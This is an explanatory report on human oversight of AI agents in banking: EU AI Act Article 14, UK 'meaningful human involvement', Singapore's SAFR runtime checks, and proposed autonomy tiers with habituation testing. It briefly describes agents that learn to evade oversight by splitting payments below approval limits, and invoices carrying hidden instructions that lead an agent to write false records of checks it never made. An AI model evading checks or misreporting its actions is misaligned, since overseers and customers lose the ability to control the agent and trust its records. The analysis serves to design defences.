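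The draft guidelines also treat linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. A bank therefore couldn't avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a mortgage decision among an agent that collects data, another that calculates a score and a third that recommends an answer.

The fraud exception keeps a tool out of the high-risk category if its main purpose is to detect fraud, even if the bank also uses its output to assess credit. If the tool mistakes a genuine payslip for a forgery, the applicant may lose a mortgage without the protection of Article 14. Article 22 may still protect the applicant, unless a law authorises the automated check. Anti-money-laundering systems don't qualify for the exception, because the Commission doesn't count laundering as financial fraud, but they generally fall outside the high-risk category for other reasons.

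### The new timetable

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. It also softened the general duty on staff training. Firms previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now have to take measures to support that understanding.

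Private firms' systems already in use on the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A credit-scoring system that a bank introduces in November 2027 could run for years without meeting Article 14, while an identical one introduced a month or two later has to comply from its first day. AI agents might lose the exemption sooner because suppliers often replace the underlying model, but it isn't clear whether a new model alone would count as a significant design change.

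### Agents and irreversible actions

The AI Act does not define "agent", as Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. The July amendment mentions agentic AI only in a list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems. According to Nannini and colleagues, the rules for an agent depend on the domain it works in, the external actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect.

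They argue that reviewing an agent's work afterwards isn't enough for some irreversible actions. The text of Article 14 supports this because it includes the power to reverse an output, which is useless once the action can't be undone. If an agent sends a customer's savings to a fraudster abroad at noon and the overseer reads the log at five, only approval before the payment or a limit on its size would have helped.

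Nannini and colleagues also warn that agents trained by reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, may learn to evade oversight. For example, an agent rewarded for finishing cases quickly might split a payment into parts too small to need approval. They therefore want limits on an agent's permissions to be placed outside the language model, as in Safin and Balta's fencing. They conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently satisfy the AI Act if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

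Deciding which actions count as irreversible is harder. A bank can reopen an account it closed by mistake, but in the meantime the customer may have missed a rent payment and lost a flat. The bank's records would show a quick and complete correction. A bank classifying its agents' actions should therefore consider what happens to the customer as well as whether its software can undo the action.

### The overseer who takes the blame

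The legal scholar Melanie Fink shares Ben Green's worry that human overseers may take the blame for failures they couldn't prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Article 14 could make it easier to blame the human reviewer. Suppose a credit-scoring system wrongly refuses 300 people. The provider can show that it built an override function, the bank can show that it trained the loan officer to use it, and both can point out that the officer never used it. This criticism would be unfair if the officer had a minute for each case and no information beyond the score, but the officer's name would still be on all 300 refusals.

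The AI Act places its duties on the provider and the bank, not on the individual officer. An officer who is blamed can also cite Article 26, which requires the bank to provide the necessary support, and a minute per case hardly meets that requirement. Fink's worry therefore seems more serious for workplace discipline and public criticism than for liability under the Act. But the officer would need evidence, and the bank usually controls the records of how many cases it assigned and how long each took.

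### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. A British lender may now refuse loans automatically without first finding an exception. It must tell applicants about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, so a life insurer can't freely automate decisions that use medical records.

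Under the new law, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), interprets this to mean that the reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take the relevant data into account. The firm should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

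The draft applies these criteria to every decision, so checking only a sample isn't enough. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as human involvement either. But a system that only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, isn't making a decision of its own. A fixed rule that closes accounts after five years without a transaction might therefore fall outside the provisions, but an agent that evaluates a customer's behaviour would be covered.

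The British draft is more demanding than Article 14 in one respect. Article 14 requires the overseer to be able to interpret and override the output, while the ICO expects the reviewer to consider the relevant data each time. The EU rules are stricter when a review fails this test, because the decision is then lawful only if an exception applies.

The ICO published its draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and expected to finish it in the summer, but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code will follow, but Arnold & Porter, in *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), does not expect it to take effect until 2027. Firms need clearer rules, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

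The ICO also asked firms to submit evidence on AI agents by 20 November. Its director of technology regulation said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*).

### The personal duties of senior managers

British financial law adds duties for individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a regulator can act against a senior manager only if it proves that the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to delegate only to an appropriate person and to oversee the delegated work effectively. An AI agent isn't a person, so it is probably safest to treat the head of the team that runs it as the delegate.

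In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT system from a supplier, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its outsourcing properly. A manager who accepts an AI supplier's accuracy figures without testing them could face similar criticism.

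Most ordinary staff at British banks also have personal duties, including a duty to act with due skill, care and diligence. The FCA can fine an analyst who breaches it, which makes Fink's worry more serious in Britain. But the FCA treats someone as having breached the duty only if they acted deliberately or fell below a standard that was reasonable in all the circumstances, which should include their workload.

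### An analyst who approves 400 closures a day

Suppose a bank's AI agent recommends closing accounts that criminals may be using, and one analyst approves 400 closures a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 72 seconds for each. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, reading all 400 would take about 67 hours, which is more than eight analysts could do in a day.

The AI Act probably doesn't require the bank to provide human oversight here. A system that looks only for fraud or money laundering isn't high-risk under the Commission's draft, so Article 14 doesn't apply. Under the Act, the bank could install the agent without a stop button, even though losing a bank account can do more harm than being refused a loan.

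Data protection law is more useful. The ICO's draft says that a freeze on a bank account can be a significant decision, and closing the account should usually count as one too. The main question then is whether the analyst really decides. The 72 seconds are strong evidence that the analyst does not, but they are not proof, because some cases may be very simple, such as an account whose owner has already admitted using a forged passport.

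In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered similar facts in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. A bank in the same position would need evidence of its analyst's qualifications and knowledge as well as a log of clicks.

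An analyst who almost always agrees with the agent may be deferring to it, or the agent may be very accurate. To find out, the bank could give the analyst 100 of the recommended closures with the recommendation hidden, mixed with 100 ordinary accounts, and enough time to read them all. If the analyst closes 97 of the 100, the recommendation has little influence. If the analyst closes only 60, the recommendation probably determines the outcome in more than a third of the closures. The agent might still be right about those customers, but the bank couldn't honestly say that a person had made the decision.

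If human review of an account closure isn't real, a bank in the EU needs an exception to the ban on solely automated decisions. It would struggle to argue that closing accounts automatically is necessary for the customer's contract, since employees can make the decision, and few customers would consent. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, allows banks to use AI in decisions about whether to keep a customer, but only with meaningful human intervention. A bank therefore couldn't use the regulation to justify closures that employees approve without real review.

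In Britain the same bank has more freedom. If the analyst reads 40 files properly and approves the other 360 without doing so, those 360 would count as solely automated decisions under the ICO's draft. The bank could still close those accounts if it gave the customers the required safeguards and used no sensitive data. But when it suspects money laundering, it often can't tell customers why it is closing their accounts, because it must not reveal that it has reported them. Those customers have little chance of contesting the decision effectively, so a review before closure protects them better.

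The bank may also have time for that review. British banks have to give 90 days' notice and reasons before closing most payment accounts opened since 28 April 2026, with exceptions that include suspected crime. Where the notice period applies, the bank could start it on the agent's recommendation and have a second analyst read the file before it ends. An immediate freeze allows no such delay, so the bank should review freezes first.

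Over 220 working days, the analyst would approve 88,000 closures. If only 1% were wrong, 880 customers would lose their accounts in error on one person's signature. The senior manager responsible would find it difficult to show that they took reasonable steps, because anyone can work out the 72 seconds from the daily target. An analyst given this target should object in writing, because a dated objection would be good evidence that the analyst took care and would prevent the manager from claiming not to have known.

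## Singapore's checks at the moment an agent acts

An analyst who gets 72 seconds for each account closure can't review it properly, and AI agents can act much faster than that. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has backed a proposal based on this limit, in which software would check every action before it takes effect and people would review only the actions the software sends them.

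The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published the proposal on 3 July 2026 as a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). "Runtime" means while a system is operating, rather than while developers are designing or testing it. MAS developed the paper with eight companies, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. The paper concerns agents that can start payments, submit trading orders, approve credit, file regulatory reports or settle insurance claims.

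### Why people can't approve every action

Suppose an agent makes a payment every two seconds, or 14,400 in eight hours. Checking each for one minute would take 240 hours, so the bank would need 30 people to check one agent's payments. The white paper calls traditional oversight of each action "operationally impossible", in a passage quoted by the software company Akka.

*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) describes three gaps that the white paper identifies in existing controls. Firms check a model before they deploy it and audit its work afterwards, but nobody checks an action at the moment the agent takes it. When an agent asks for help, it typically sends an email or a dashboard alert, with no deadline and no audit record. Each firm has also built its own safeguards, which don't work with those of other firms.

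If an action is hard to undo, a check beforehand helps much more than an equally good check afterwards. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments and gets 100 wrong. Reconciliation later finds 75 of them, but the bank can recover only one in five of those, so 85 wrong payments stand. If a check before payment stops 60 of the 100, reconciliation finds 30 of the other 40, the bank recovers six, and 34 stand. The real figure would probably be somewhat higher than 34, because errors that pass the first check tend to be harder to find.

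### How an action passes through the checks

Boksic and Fintech News Singapore describe the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent proposes an action instead of carrying it out. It submits a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it wants to do and how it got there, including the tools it used, the data it retrieved and the checks it performed.
2. Software confirms which registered agent is making the proposal. If it can't, the other checks are pointless, because it doesn't know whose permissions apply.
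3. Software compares the proposal with the agent's mandate, which sets out what the agent may do, and with the firm's own controls. Some controls are fixed rules, such as a spending limit. Others assess the quality of the agent's evidence and often produce a probability instead of a yes or no.
4. A "disposition engine" chooses one of four outcomes. It can carry out the action, carry it out and flag it for monitoring, send it to a person, or block it.
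5. An audit log records the proposal, the rules applied and the outcome.

SAFR sets the level of delegation for each action rather than for the agent as a whole. The same agent can pay a small regular bill on its own but needs approval to pay a large, unusual one. To know how much autonomy the agent has, a manager must therefore look at the thresholds.

Flagging an action for monitoring is a detective control, so it suits actions that the firm can reverse, such as moving money between a customer's own accounts. If the money has gone to a stranger abroad, the flag helps the bank discover the loss sooner but doesn't help it recover the money.

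The identity check depends on agents identifying themselves. Goh (2026), in *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, reports that MAS's chief, Chia Der Jiun, warned consumers in November not to share their login details with agents because safeguards are still too weak. If an agent logs in with a customer's password, the bank sees only the customer and has no agent's mandate to check. MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol that would let banks verify the identity and authority of customers' agents.

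### What sends an action to a person

The disposition engine takes account of five factors, and each firm sets its own thresholds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Factor | A payment that is more likely to go to a person |
| --- | --- |
| Reversibility | A transfer abroad that the bank can't recall |
| Financial materiality | S$15,000 rather than S$150 |
| Severity of the impact on the customer | A payment that leaves a company unable to pay wages |
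| Regulatory sensitivity | A payment to someone whose name resembles one on a sanctions list |
| Novelty or anomaly | The first payment to a new account |

These factors suit payments better than money-laundering alerts. When an agent closes the café's alert, no money moves, the customer notices nothing, the bank can reopen the file, and the agent has closed hundreds of similar alerts that day. Only regulatory sensitivity is a reason for a person to review the decision. The white paper lists compliance triage among its five areas of application, so a bank that uses SAFR for triage would have to give that factor a lot of weight. The bank should also judge reversibility by whether it can still meet its legal duty to report on time, since reopening a file doesn't undo a missed deadline.

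### Paying a supplier

Suppose a furniture company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The agent's mandate allows payments to suppliers on an approved list, up to S$20,000 per payment and S$100,000 a day. The agent proposes five payments.

| Proposed payment | What the software finds | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S$6,000 to a regular supplier for chairs that arrived | Nothing wrong | Paid |
| S$6,000 to a company that isn't on the list | Outside the mandate | Blocked |
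| S$15,000 to a regular supplier whose account number changed yesterday | Within the limits, but unusual | Sent to a person |
| S$9,000 to a regular supplier that usually charges S$5,000 | Within the limits, slightly unusual | Paid and flagged |
| S$6,000 to a regular supplier for chairs that never arrived | Nothing wrong | Paid |

The third payment shows what a human reviewer can add. Fraudsters often pose as a supplier and send new account details, and the invoice may look perfect. A reviewer can check whether the new details are genuine in two minutes by phoning the supplier on its old number, but will probably approve the payment after only rereading the invoice.

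The last payment is permitted but mistaken, and the software treats it the same as the first. The check would stop it if the company added a rule that compares each invoice with the delivery record, as accounting staff do for an ordinary purchase. But somebody has to think of that rule in advance, and it still fails if the warehouse recorded the delivery by mistake.

The software would also not flag a capital return that gives modified mortgages the wrong risk weight. The return should go to a person before the agent files it because of its regulatory sensitivity, but that person still has to check the agent's mapping against the regulation.

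### When the agent's own account is false

The white paper acknowledges that having the agent write the governance envelope is a weakness. A criminal can hide instructions in a document the agent reads, such as an invoice. An agent that follows those instructions may write a consistent record of checks it never made.

Boksic suggests comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's calls to other software. Boksic's company, Treblle, sells tools that keep such records and would benefit from this advice, but accountants compare a company's books with its bank statements for the same reason.

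Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to install SAFR. Either the agent produces a record before each action, or a gateway intercepts the agent's calls to other systems. The gateway is probably harder to evade, provided the agent has no other route to the payment system. However, the intercepted call contains the amount and the account number but may not include the agent's reason for paying. A bank could use both methods and block any payment for which the agent's record doesn't match the intercepted call.

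### Trials so far, and SAFR's legal standing

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) reports that industry members have applied SAFR in three main areas. In payments and treasury work, agents carry out routine transactions within set mandates. In wealth management, they review documents and write structured assessments for compliance review. In client engagement, they draft material for staff. Only the first area clearly involves agents that act on their own. The law firm's summary mentions gains in efficiency but gives no figures for how many wrong actions the checks stopped or how many correct ones they delayed.

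No bank has to adopt SAFR. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and that it doesn't anticipate what future guidance will contain. MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, made no commitment and gave no timeline when responding to a question about whether SAFR could become mandatory, Fintech News Singapore reports. He said MAS would keep developing good practices with the industry through its new Future of Finance Institute.

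The institute, which will support trials of SAFR, has since begun work with a focus on AI. Tan (2026) reported this on 3 November in *MAS’ Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus*. Two weeks later, in *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, Gan (2026) named safe transactions by agents as one of three national AI missions for financial services.

### What MAS expects of every financial firm

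MAS set out its expectations in its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, issued on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, which the American guidance on model risk leaves out. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence in itself, but how well a firm follows them can affect MAS's assessment of its risk.

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four key expectations. Firms should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of third-party AI, and do all this in proportion to the risk. The board and senior management are responsible for the first expectation and should also set the firm's risk appetite, meaning how much risk it is willing to accept.

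The checks should be proportionate to what MAS calls materiality. In its November 2025 draft, MAS asked firms to rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. For the furniture company's bank, impact includes how much money the agent could lose, and complexity includes how hard the agent's behaviour is to understand. Reliance is greater when the agent has more autonomy and people are less involved, so it rises if the bank lets the agent make payments that it previously only suggested.

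If an analyst approves everything without reading it and the bank still counts this as human involvement, the bank will rate its reliance on the agent too low. It will then test and monitor the agent less than it should, because the draft made the controls proportionate to materiality.

The draft treated human oversight as one of the controls over a system's life cycle, along with testing, monitoring and change management. MAS has kept its principles-based approach, which leaves firms to assess how best to meet its expectations. A bank therefore still has to decide how many errors its reviewers should catch, and should be ready to show MAS how it knows they catch that many.

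The clearest change from the draft guidelines is the timetable. MAS originally proposed a single 12-month transition period, according to Linklaters' *Singapore*. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that firms should now meet Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. Digital Policy Alert describes the first phase as covering oversight and risk management systems, and the second as covering life cycle controls and the firm's capabilities.

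A bank may therefore have to rate its payments agent as highly material a year before it must have the matching controls in place. That order makes sense because the rating determines which controls the bank needs. But the agent can make payments throughout that year, so a cautious bank would introduce the controls for its riskiest agents first.

MAS also seems to have given suppliers more prominence. Third-party AI is now one of the four key expectations, whereas the MAS summary of the draft named four areas as oversight, risk management systems, life cycle controls, and capabilities. This matters most for agents built on a supplier's model.

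MAS intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful. Until then, firms can use a toolkit that an industry consortium produced under MAS's Project MindForge. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) reports that the toolkit was published in March 2026 with a practical handbook, and that it covers agents as well as older kinds of AI. SAFR builds on this toolkit by applying safeguards when an agent acts.

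### Tying an agent's limits to what it can undo

Singapore also has a framework for AI agents in all industries. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the country's media and telecommunications, launched it on 22 January 2026. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

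The first of the framework's four parts covers assessing and limiting risks in advance. When an organisation decides which tasks and tools to give an agent, it should consider whether it can reverse the agent's actions. An agent that only reads supplier records needs fewer limits than one that can delete them. The framework also suggests human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making payments.

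SAFR is more permissive about payments. Reversibility is only one of its five factors, so an agent may make a small irreversible payment without asking anyone. This is reasonable if the bank can afford the worst case. The threshold should depend on whose money it is as well as on the amount, because a company can absorb a S$6,000 loss on chairs, but a pensioner who loses the same sum may not be able to pay the rent.

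### Errors that nobody wrote a rule for

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) points out that a user who gives an agent a goal also gives it room to decide how to pursue that goal. Nobody can list every step the agent might take, so rules written in advance will miss some errors.

A mandate that lists what the agent may do and blocks everything else deals with part of this problem. If the furniture company's agent tries to take out a loan to pay a supplier, the software will stop it even if nobody foresaw this. The mandate can't stop errors in what the agent is allowed to do, such as paying for missing chairs.

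Limits at least cap the damage from those errors. An agent with a limit of S$100,000 a day can't spend more than that in a day, even if it misreads every invoice. If staff reconcile the accounts once a week, it can lose at most S$500,000 in five working days. Daily reconciliation would cut this to S$100,000, and so would a daily limit of S$20,000 with weekly reconciliation. A limit on each payment isn't enough by itself, because an agent could make thousands of small payments.

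Ravi Menon, who used to run MAS, asked in November why anyone would give an AI agent looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager (Tan, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*, 2026). There is a good case for making the agent's limits tighter. A manager who misunderstands an instruction may make a few bad trades before a colleague notices, while an agent can make hundreds in the same time. The Financial Stability Board warned in June that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed" (The Business Times, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026).

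### When escalations outnumber reviewers

A bank can catch more errors by having people review more of an agent's actions, but this soon creates too much work. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions a day, of which 100 are wrong. The table compares two invented thresholds for review.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong actions sent to a person | 80 | 60 |
| Correct actions sent to a person | 495 | 99 |
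| Review time at five minutes each | 48 hours | 13 hours |
| Wrong actions that nobody reviews | 20 | 40 |

The strict threshold sends reviewers more of the wrong actions, but it requires six full-time reviewers. If the bank has only two, they get 100 seconds for each case. Suppose they then notice half of the wrong actions, which is 40. With the looser threshold they have the full five minutes for each case, and if they notice 90% of the wrong actions sent to them, they catch 54. The looser threshold is then the better choice for a bank with two reviewers.

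Under both thresholds, errors are much more common among the cases reviewers see than among all cases, which should help reviewers stay alert. About one in seven of the cases they see is wrong under the strict threshold and more than one in three under the looser one, compared with one in 100 overall.

The bank also has to decide what happens if nobody answers in time. For a payment, the safe default is usually to wait, because a supplier can tolerate a day's delay. For a suspicious activity report or a capital return, waiting can breach the duty to file on time. These cases need an internal deadline well before the legal one, and a second person who receives the case if the first doesn't respond.

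These thresholds can also become outdated. A reader's letter in The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (2026), argues that keeping a person in the loop is not enough by itself, and that banks should revisit their escalation points as agents take on new tasks. For example, a threshold that worked for domestic suppliers may be too loose once the agent starts paying foreign ones, because payments abroad are harder to recover.

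Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider retaining overall accountability more important than human review. Accountability gives managers a reason to look for errors, but they still need a way to find them. Under SAFR, accountability should fall mainly on whoever sets the thresholds, because moving from the strict threshold to the looser one lets another 20 wrong actions a day pass unreviewed, or 4,400 over 220 working days. A bank should know who approved such a change and what evidence they had.

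### Reading the audit log

SAFR's audit log is append-only, so staff can add entries but not alter old ones. Each entry records the governance envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time spent at each stage. An auditor can use the entry to reconstruct why the software allowed a payment, though not necessarily why the agent proposed it. The log should narrow what Han calls the Verifiability Gap.

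The times recorded in the log could be especially useful. If the log includes the human stage, they would show if a reviewer had approved 50 payments in ten seconds, without anyone having to leak internal records. They would also protect a reviewer whom the bank blames for missing an error it gave them too little time to find.

But a log doesn't help anyone correct an error until someone reads it. *Article 14 at runtime*, a contribution to Futurium, a website hosted by the European Commission, argues that effective oversight can't consist of a log that nobody reads, a dashboard of monthly averages or a review queue that flags every event. Tech Policy Press reports that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. An agent that makes a payment every two seconds would make 3,600 payments in that time.

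Nobody can read 14,400 entries a day either, so the bank has to choose which ones to check. Software can watch for sudden changes, such as a jump in payments to one supplier, and pause the agent within seconds. Staff can examine a random sample of the payments that went through automatically, which is the only part of this process likely to reveal a mistake like the missing chairs. They should compare each sampled payment with evidence from outside the log, such as by asking the warehouse whether the chairs arrived.

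The log also lets a bank test a new rule before adopting it. Each entry preserves the agent's proposal, so the bank can run last month's proposals through the rule and count how many correct payments it would have delayed and how many known errors it would have stopped. If the rule would have stopped only three of 30 known wrong payments, the bank needs a different one.

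## A proposal to certify how far an agent can be trusted

The times in an approval log can also show how autonomous an agent is in practice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a firm may describe an agent as human-approved only if its logs show that people examine what they approve. If the logs show that people approve by reflex, the agent counts as more autonomous, however the firm has configured it.

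Hsu used to run the OCC as Acting Comptroller of the Currency. His five co-authors come from MLCommons (a non-profit consortium that runs AI benchmarks), the software company Zendesk, the Wharton School and the University of Edinburgh. The paper is a working draft, circulated for comment in September 2026, so its details may change. It grew out of an MLCommons working group that Hsu co-chairs and that includes several banks. In July the group told the Financial Stability Board that uncertainty about how regulators would react was holding many banks back from using agents (MLCommons, *Response to the FSB Consultation Report*, 2026). Its members therefore want better evidence partly so that banks can adopt agents faster.

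### A claim that a test can disprove

Under the draft, a firm would make a "bounded claim" about each agent it runs, stating that the agent works reliably at a certain level of autonomy, in a certain area of business, for certain kinds of action and under certain controls. The firm would record this claim and the evidence for it in an Agent Reliability Profile. A test can disprove a specific claim, but not one as vague as "our agent is safe". For example, "our agent can only read customer data" is false if the agent's login also lets it change the data.

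Each profile covers one deployment, which includes the model, the software around it, its tools, its access rights and the person accountable for it. Two banks that buy the same agent need separate profiles, because one may run it on test data while the other connects it to live payments. A supplier's test results can support a profile but can't replace it.

Hsu and colleagues call the four parts of the claim axes. The first is the autonomy tier. The second is the operating domain, for which they list 52 candidate uses, from mortgage origination to repairing failed wire transfers. An agent should notice when a case lies outside its domain and then stop, refuse or ask for help. The third is a list of permitted actions and a list of prohibited ones. The fourth covers the controls around the agent, such as payment caps, approval steps and a tested off switch. The draft lists 55 controls. Checks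 at the moment of action, as in SAFR, would also belong here.

### The five autonomy tiers

The tiers resemble the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Each tier depends on what the agent does and on who or what takes over when it can't continue. The last column gives the closest of Han's four levels of delegation.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over | Level of delegation |
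| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but can't act | A person does the task anyway | Assist or recommend |
| T1 | Carries out single actions at a person's request | The person | Assist |
| T2 | Carries out a task in several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person | Act with approval |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or when a set trigger occurs | The person, after a handover | Act autonomously |
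| T4 | Acts without approval, while software blocks anything outside its limits | The system, which goes into a tested safe state | Act autonomously |

If the firm can't specify an agent's limits or fallback, the agent gets the status U, for "unprofiled". The firm must then fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

The draft divides autonomous action into two tiers, T3 and T4. In one of its T3 examples, an agent closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trading and escalates any that involve a restricted security. Nasdaq Verafin's auto-dispositioning would probably also be T3, because the agent closes the alerts it classifies as harmless and passes on the rest. Software that declines a card payment within milliseconds is T4, because nobody could step in that quickly.

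"Recommend" matches the tiers less closely because it describes a kind of action. An agent that works through an alert in several steps but may only recommend an outcome can be T2, although it is one level lower on Han's scale. A manager therefore needs to know both the tier and the list of permitted actions.

### Twelve classes of action

The draft sorts actions mainly by how hard they are to undo.

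| Class | Example | Can the firm undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 Read | Look up transactions | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Score or reconcile data | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Prepare a regulatory filing | Fully |
| A4 Recommend or route | Recommend closing an alert | Fully |
| A5 Write internally | Add a case note | Yes |
| A6 Commit internally | Close a case | Partly |
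| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer | With difficulty |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Submit a return or suspicious activity report | No, and it has legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | No, and it adds to other risks |
| A12 Delegate | Create another agent | It multiplies what the agent can do |

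Drafting a return and filing it are seven classes apart, even though both may involve the same figures. Staff can delete a bad draft, and nobody outside the bank will have relied on it. Amending a filed return doesn't undo the original breach, and amending a suspicious activity report can't undo an investigation the police have already begun.

The rating for closing a case (A6) seems too mild for money-laundering alerts. Closing a case counts as partly reversible and ranks below an email to a customer because staff can reopen the file, but reopening it doesn't undo a missed reporting deadline. The profile can record this, because its operating domain includes the consequences of failure.

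Several agents together can also do something that none of them is allowed to do alone. If one retrieves account data, another prepares a payment and a third submits it, the group can move money. Hsu and colleagues would record that combined ability in the profile and test the group as a whole.

### When an approval doesn't count

Under the draft, the software's settings are only initial evidence of an agent's tier. To claim T2, a firm also has to show how reviewers use their power to approve. The evidence includes how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows the specific account or payment the action will affect. If reviewers consistently approve by reflex, the agent becomes T3.

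This matters because a T3 agent has to pass different tests. The firm must measure how accurately the agent decides when to ask for help, how quickly a person responds, how long that person needs to take proper control, and what the agent does in the meantime. A bank whose policy allows only T2 agents to close accounts would also be breaking that policy by using a T3 agent. A bank could be in this position if it relies on the analyst with 72 seconds for each closure. It could then hire more analysts or openly accept a higher tier, but it couldn't keep describing the closures as human-approved.

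*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an earlier essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, proposes that a third party issue "autonomy certificates", which would lapse when the agent or its environment changed. Testers would first run the agent alone, then let a standby user give it increasing help until it succeeded. This would measure how much help the agent needs, but not whether a tired analyst with hundreds of cases to clear would provide it. The essay leaves open how to prevent rubber-stamping, the problem that the log test addresses.

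However, the logs can be misleading. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% in the later ones, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

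Suppliers updated the agents during the study, so the agents may have deserved more trust by then, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality to check this. But reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests they were looking less closely.

The median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think most of this was time in a queue. A bank that measured its approvals the same way could mistake longer waits for more careful review. It should measure from when the analyst opens the file, although a file may be open but unread.

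Rejection rates are ambiguous too. Five rejections in 1,000 proposals could mean that the agent made five errors and the reviewer caught them all, or that it made 50 and the reviewer caught only five.

### Planting wrong proposals

To tell these cases apart, Hsu and colleagues suggest "habituation testing", in which the firm plants wrong proposals among the real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. For a money-laundering alert, it could work like this:

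1. The bank takes a real alert and writes a recommendation with a serious mistake in it, such as closing the alert because of a house sale that appears nowhere in the file.
2. The recommendation goes into an analyst's normal queue and looks like any other.
3. If the analyst approves it, software blocks the closure before it takes effect.
4. The log records whether the analyst caught the mistake, and the real alert goes back for a proper decision.

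The last step needs care because a reporting deadline may be running on the real alert. The bank could avoid this by using cases it has already resolved, as long as the analysts don't recognise them.

The bank also has to count how many correct proposals its reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejected everything would be useless despite catching every planted error.

### What catching 40 out of 50 allows a firm to claim

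Suppose a bank plants 50 wrong proposals and its reviewers catch 40. The catch rate in the test is 80%, but another 50 might have given a somewhat different result. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With a catch rate p, n planted errors and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

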